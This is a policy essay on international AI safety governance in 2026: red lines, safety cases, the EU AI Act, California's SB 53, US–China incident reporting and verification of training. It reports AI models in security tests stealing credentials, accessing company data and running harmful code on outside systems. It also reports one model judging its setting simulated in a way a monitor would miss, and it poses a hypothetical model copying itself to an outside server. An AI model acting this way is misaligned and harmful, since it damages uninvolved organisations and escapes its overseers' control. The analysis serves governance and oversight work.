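The Beijing line covers attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of one company's data, and harmful code from another test ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and it gave no estimate of financial loss. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, but a lawsuit does not establish the size of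 a loss.

Nobody has published evidence that the incidents caused serious financial losses. The Beijing signatories set no measure of "equivalent harm", so it is impossible to settle whether stolen data and credentials qualify. California's law on frontier AI does set a measure, defining a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm reported from these tests is far below those thresholds.

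However, the Beijing line limits what an AI system is *able* to do. A model that can break into many well-protected systems without guidance could surely cause serious financial losses. If so, Astra had crossed the line by September 2026, on OpenAI's own assessment.

A developer could reply that the "system" includes the model's safeguards. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But companies often test models without safeguards, as Anthropic did here, and a thief who copied a model could also run it without them. For a rule about ability, it is better to measure the model without safeguards.

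The incidents also show a gap in the order of the Venice steps. The models did this damage during tests meant to reveal whether they were dangerous, before a safety case would have been due. Developers of such models would have to show, before testing begins, that the tests themselves are safe.

Monitoring and audits look more important too, though automated monitoring has limits. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January but came to light only in August. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. An outside auditor might have questioned the July account sooner.

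### Self-improvement with human approval

AI does a growing share of AI research. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The Beijing red line on self-improvement exempts improvements that humans explicitly approve and assist. Because people still approve and supervise Claude's work, it does not obviously breach this line.

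The red line could still restrict developers in two ways. First, the signatories required both approval and assistance, so a system that did all the research itself would cross the line even if a manager approved every step. Second, the line depends on what a system is able to do. A model that carries out most of a research project under supervision may be able to complete one unsupervised, and a regulator could find out only by testing it with less and less human help.

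Neither reading gives a regulator much to enforce, because the signatories did not define how much human assistance is enough. As human involvement gradually shrinks from designing experiments to approving them, there is no clear point at which the line is crossed. The line also does not limit how fast approved improvement may go. It covers a model that escapes human direction better than a company that willingly hands over more of its research to AI each month.

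### What companies had to do by late 2026

The closest legal counterpart to the Venice framework is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to define levels of risk, to send regulators a safety report on each model at release and, with some exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. In October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

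California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. It does not require the state or anyone else to approve a model.

Company frameworks supply most of the actual thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A company can rewrite its own rules, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was doing so in August 2026.

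Outside scrutiny has grown through private agreements. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. These agreements come close to providing the access to staff, systems and records that the Venice signatories wanted, but no state requires them and the companies set the terms.

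The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than the Venice proposal. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. The auditor would examine a company's controls and report to its board, whereas the Venice signatories wanted developers to prove to a public authority that their systems were safe.

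| Venice element | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines on capability | Highest risk levels in company frameworks | No common legal limit |
| Early-warning thresholds | Company frameworks; risk levels under the EU code | Companies set the levels; SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow their frameworks |
| Safety case | Safety reports under the EU code; occasional published cases | EU duty to assess and reduce risk is binding; the safety-case format is not |
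| Independent audit | Embedded evaluators; EU code; White House accord | Voluntary |
| Expert approval before release | None | No |
| Incident reporting | EU AI Act; SB 53 | Yes |
| Run-time checks and shutdown | Company safeguards, as on Astra | No specific legal requirement |
| Engineers' duty to the public | Whistleblower protection in SB 53 | Protection is binding; there is no duty |
| Mutual recognition | None | No |

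The American government has nevertheless intervened in a release. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 model to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). If the government can vet a model's customers, it could presumably also demand a safety case for the model.

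Mutual recognition of safety assessments looks further off. Until 11 October 2026 the same administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. Countries can hardly accept each other's assessments if one can block the other's testers from using the model.

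## Emergency agreements between states and how to verify them

A safety case makes a developer accountable only to its own government, but the developer's model could harm people in any country. States would therefore plan together and warn one another under the proposed emergency preparedness agreements.

### From national authorities to a global regime

The text published by IDAIS implies a sequence of five steps:

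1. Each state sets up an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders.
2. An international body brings these authorities together, and they draw up a global plan for severe incidents.
3. Every state adopts a minimum set of measures. Developers register and disclose their advanced models, authorities report incidents, and tripwires and contingency plans settle the response in advance.
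4. Over time, the body sets common standards and uses verification to enforce them, perhaps by making access to markets depend on compliance.
5. In the long run, a stronger regime prevents anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

The Venice Statement says the body would "ensure" that states adopt the minimum measures, but gives it no means of doing so before the fourth step. Until then, a state that refused to register its models would face little more than criticism.

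Registration also needs a threshold, which the statement does not set. Most proposals for international agreements use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because officials can measure it more easily than danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so any threshold would soon be out of date. One draft treaty would require members to review the threshold at least once a year. Other researchers think it may need revising every couple of months, which is very fast for diplomacy.

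### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a company in country A registers a new model with A's national authority and agrees to a tripwire under which, if the model copies itself to a computer outside the company's control, the company must stop every running copy, halt training and report immediately. These details are invented, because the Venice signatories named the measures without specifying them. The company then finds a copy of the model on a rented server in country B.

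- The company stops the model. It tells A's authority which version escaped, where it went, what it can do and which passwords it may hold.
- A's authority confirms the shutdown, calls its counterpart in B and alerts other states through the international body.
- B's authority orders the server's owner to disconnect it and preserve the evidence, then searches for further copies.
- Authorities elsewhere check their registers for models with similar safeguards and warn the developers.
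- The company restarts the model only after A's authority accepts a revised safety case. The authority then sends the other states a report on the cause.

Registration saves time here because officials can look up what the model can do. The contingency plan matters because B's authority must already have the legal power to disconnect a server when an emergency happens.

The tripwire takes the decision to stop away from the company when stopping would cost it the most, but it also makes false alarms costly. If automatic monitors check 100 million sessions a day and wrongly flag one in a million, they raise 100 false alarms daily. No company would shut down its main product that often, so a person would have to confirm most alarms first, which would delay the response to a real escape.

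The next morning, B's government wants to know whether the company really stopped the model. So far it has only A's word.

### Checking developers and checking states

A state's authority can send inspectors to a company on its territory, demand records and punish the company for lying. Another state's authority can do none of this there, and it also has to consider that the company's government may be helping it hide something. The Venice signatories hoped that methods developed for domestic checks would later work between states, for example to confirm that a state had declared its significant training runs. The means they named were independent audits, software records and features built into chips.

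Audits are the most mature verification method. Auditors can interview staff, read internal documents and test the model, so they can establish whether a company follows its own rules. Their tests of the model prove less. Scholefield and colleagues note that even Britain's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can currently certify a system as safe. Audits also expose more than other methods, because an auditor with useful access sees training methods and perhaps the model's weights. American companies have accepted American and British evaluators on negotiated terms, but they would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors the same access. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists secure access for independent third parties as a research priority.

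Software records can show that a training run went as the developer declared. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer keeps tamper-resistant records of the partly trained model at intervals. An inspector later repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the results match the records. If the developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, an inspector who repeats 60 stretches has about a 95% chance of detecting the falsification (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

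The inspector would need the training data and code, so the check would have to happen somewhere neither side could copy them. Companies already keep logs, but a system that rival governments would trust is still being researched. The records also cannot rule out a second, undeclared training run. The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their own staff may struggle to verify that oversight.

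Monitoring features built into chips could help find undeclared training runs, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed adding a separate processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor how the chips are used. The processor could confirm that a run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model or its data. Of the three methods, this one in principle exposes the fewest secrets, but it is the least mature, and the chips already in data centres were built without the processor.

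Each side would also have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, so Beijing would probably distrust a monitoring device in American hardware. China may also need less American hardware in future. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own.

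*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies with 1,386 signatories, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace frontier progress deliberately. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

### The arms-control precedent

The Venice statement ends by noting that trusted verification has allowed states to make agreements despite geopolitical tensions. It gives no example, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a good one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

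Votkinsk still produced a permitted missile that looked like a banned one from the outside. The Americans therefore X-rayed part of some missiles as they left the plant, which was enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the whole design. Researchers want AI verification to work similarly, so that inspectors learn the answer to an agreed question and little else. Soviet leaders had resisted inspections on their territory for decades before they agreed to the treaty, which suggests that attitudes can change.

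Most differences between AI and missiles make verification harder. Inspectors can watch a missile burn, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. The chips that train a dangerous model also do ordinary commercial work. Private companies own most frontier models and guard their secrets from governments and each other. New models appear within months, whereas the treaty took most of a decade to negotiate.

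The chips themselves are more like missiles, because they are physical, countable and made in a few factories. They are also concentrated in a few countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. An agreement between the two could therefore cover around 90% of that capacity.

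The treaty's end is less encouraging. Inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

One objection to the Venice plan is that rivals will refuse intrusive checks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes US–China talks on AI safety as vulnerable to concerns over access, verification and relative advantage. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices and avoid arms-control-style bargaining.

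The objection is strongest against the later steps. A warning about an escaped model is useful even if the recipient cannot inspect the sender's laboratories. Both countries may also have something to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that went beyond the intended scope of safety tests in 2026.

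The two governments have moved slowly in this direction. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society, and the two governments agreed to new talks only when Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026.

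In September 2026 American officials proposed a system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that the discussion did not cover controls on chip exports. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical.

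The channel is a first version of the incident reporting that the Venice signatories wanted. However, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In the hypothetical case above, A could call B, but B would have no stated obligation to act. The announcements also don't provide for model registration, tripwires or verification.

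Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions whether the separate November dialogue took place. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Venice signatories wanted safety talks to continue alongside such competition, but each new restriction gives Beijing less reason to admit inspectors.

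### An international body with the right members

No existing organisation does what the Venice signatories had in mind. The closest early attempt was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched in San Francisco in November 2024. They planned to share research, run joint tests and develop common guidance. The network gave national authorities a place to meet, but its mission statement does not provide for registration, tripwires or emergency plans, and China is not a member. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

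The United States has the most computing power of any country, but it has not completed even the first step, a capable national authority. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of June 2026 that lets developers choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and it is unclear how they will work with the government's existing centre for testing AI models.

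IDAIS returned to the problem in Shanghai in July 2025, at a dialogue about AI systems that deceive their developers. According to IDAIS, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also repeated the Venice demand for safety assurance from developers and added a call for systems that are safe by design. The call for verifiable red lines was an improvement on Beijing, where the signatories had drawn red lines that nobody knew how to measure. A fifth dialogue was planned for early 2026, but in July 2026 the IDAIS website still listed Shanghai as its latest dialogue, so the meeting had probably been delayed or dropped.

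Meanwhile, governments have been forming separate groups. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. All 193 UN member states could attend the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month, but it has a mandate for only one more session. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

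This division is a problem for the fourth Venice step, because a threat to withhold market access works best when the governments of large markets make it together. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government or bloc with a large market can still act alone, as the EU does by applying its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there. But losing a market matters little to a military laboratory, or to a company that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use.

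### The October 2026 letter and its critics

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, revived the idea of an international body in a narrower form. Reuters reports that the body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. The registry would eventually become public. Developers would initially isolate advanced models from outside networks, under independent oversight. These measures would help close the gap that the 2026 security tests exposed in the Venice framework.

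| Initiative | Venice elements | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network, November 2024 | Meetings of national authorities, joint testing | China, emergency measures |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines, safety assurance, international body, verification | Commitments by states |
| US–China channel, September 2026 | Incident reporting between two states | Alert thresholds, required responses, verification |
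| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | International body, incident registry, independent oversight | Commitments by states |

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of an existential risk. He has a point about the causes, since several tests went wrong because someone had left them connected to the internet. Plane crashes are often engineering failures too, and countries report and investigate them so that other airlines can avoid the same mistakes. The 2026 Singapore Consensus found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and concluded that developers need stronger incentives to use them. LeCun's view is therefore compatible with incident reporting and containment standards, but it is a more serious objection to the final Venice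 step, a regime that stops some models from being built.

Four days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen said the EU's AI Act was sufficient for rogue AI. The Act requires companies that put their models on the European market to report incidents, but it cannot oblige the US or Chinese government to warn anyone. If country B in the example were an EU member, the European Commission might be able to fine the company afterwards, but the Act would not require A's government to call that night.
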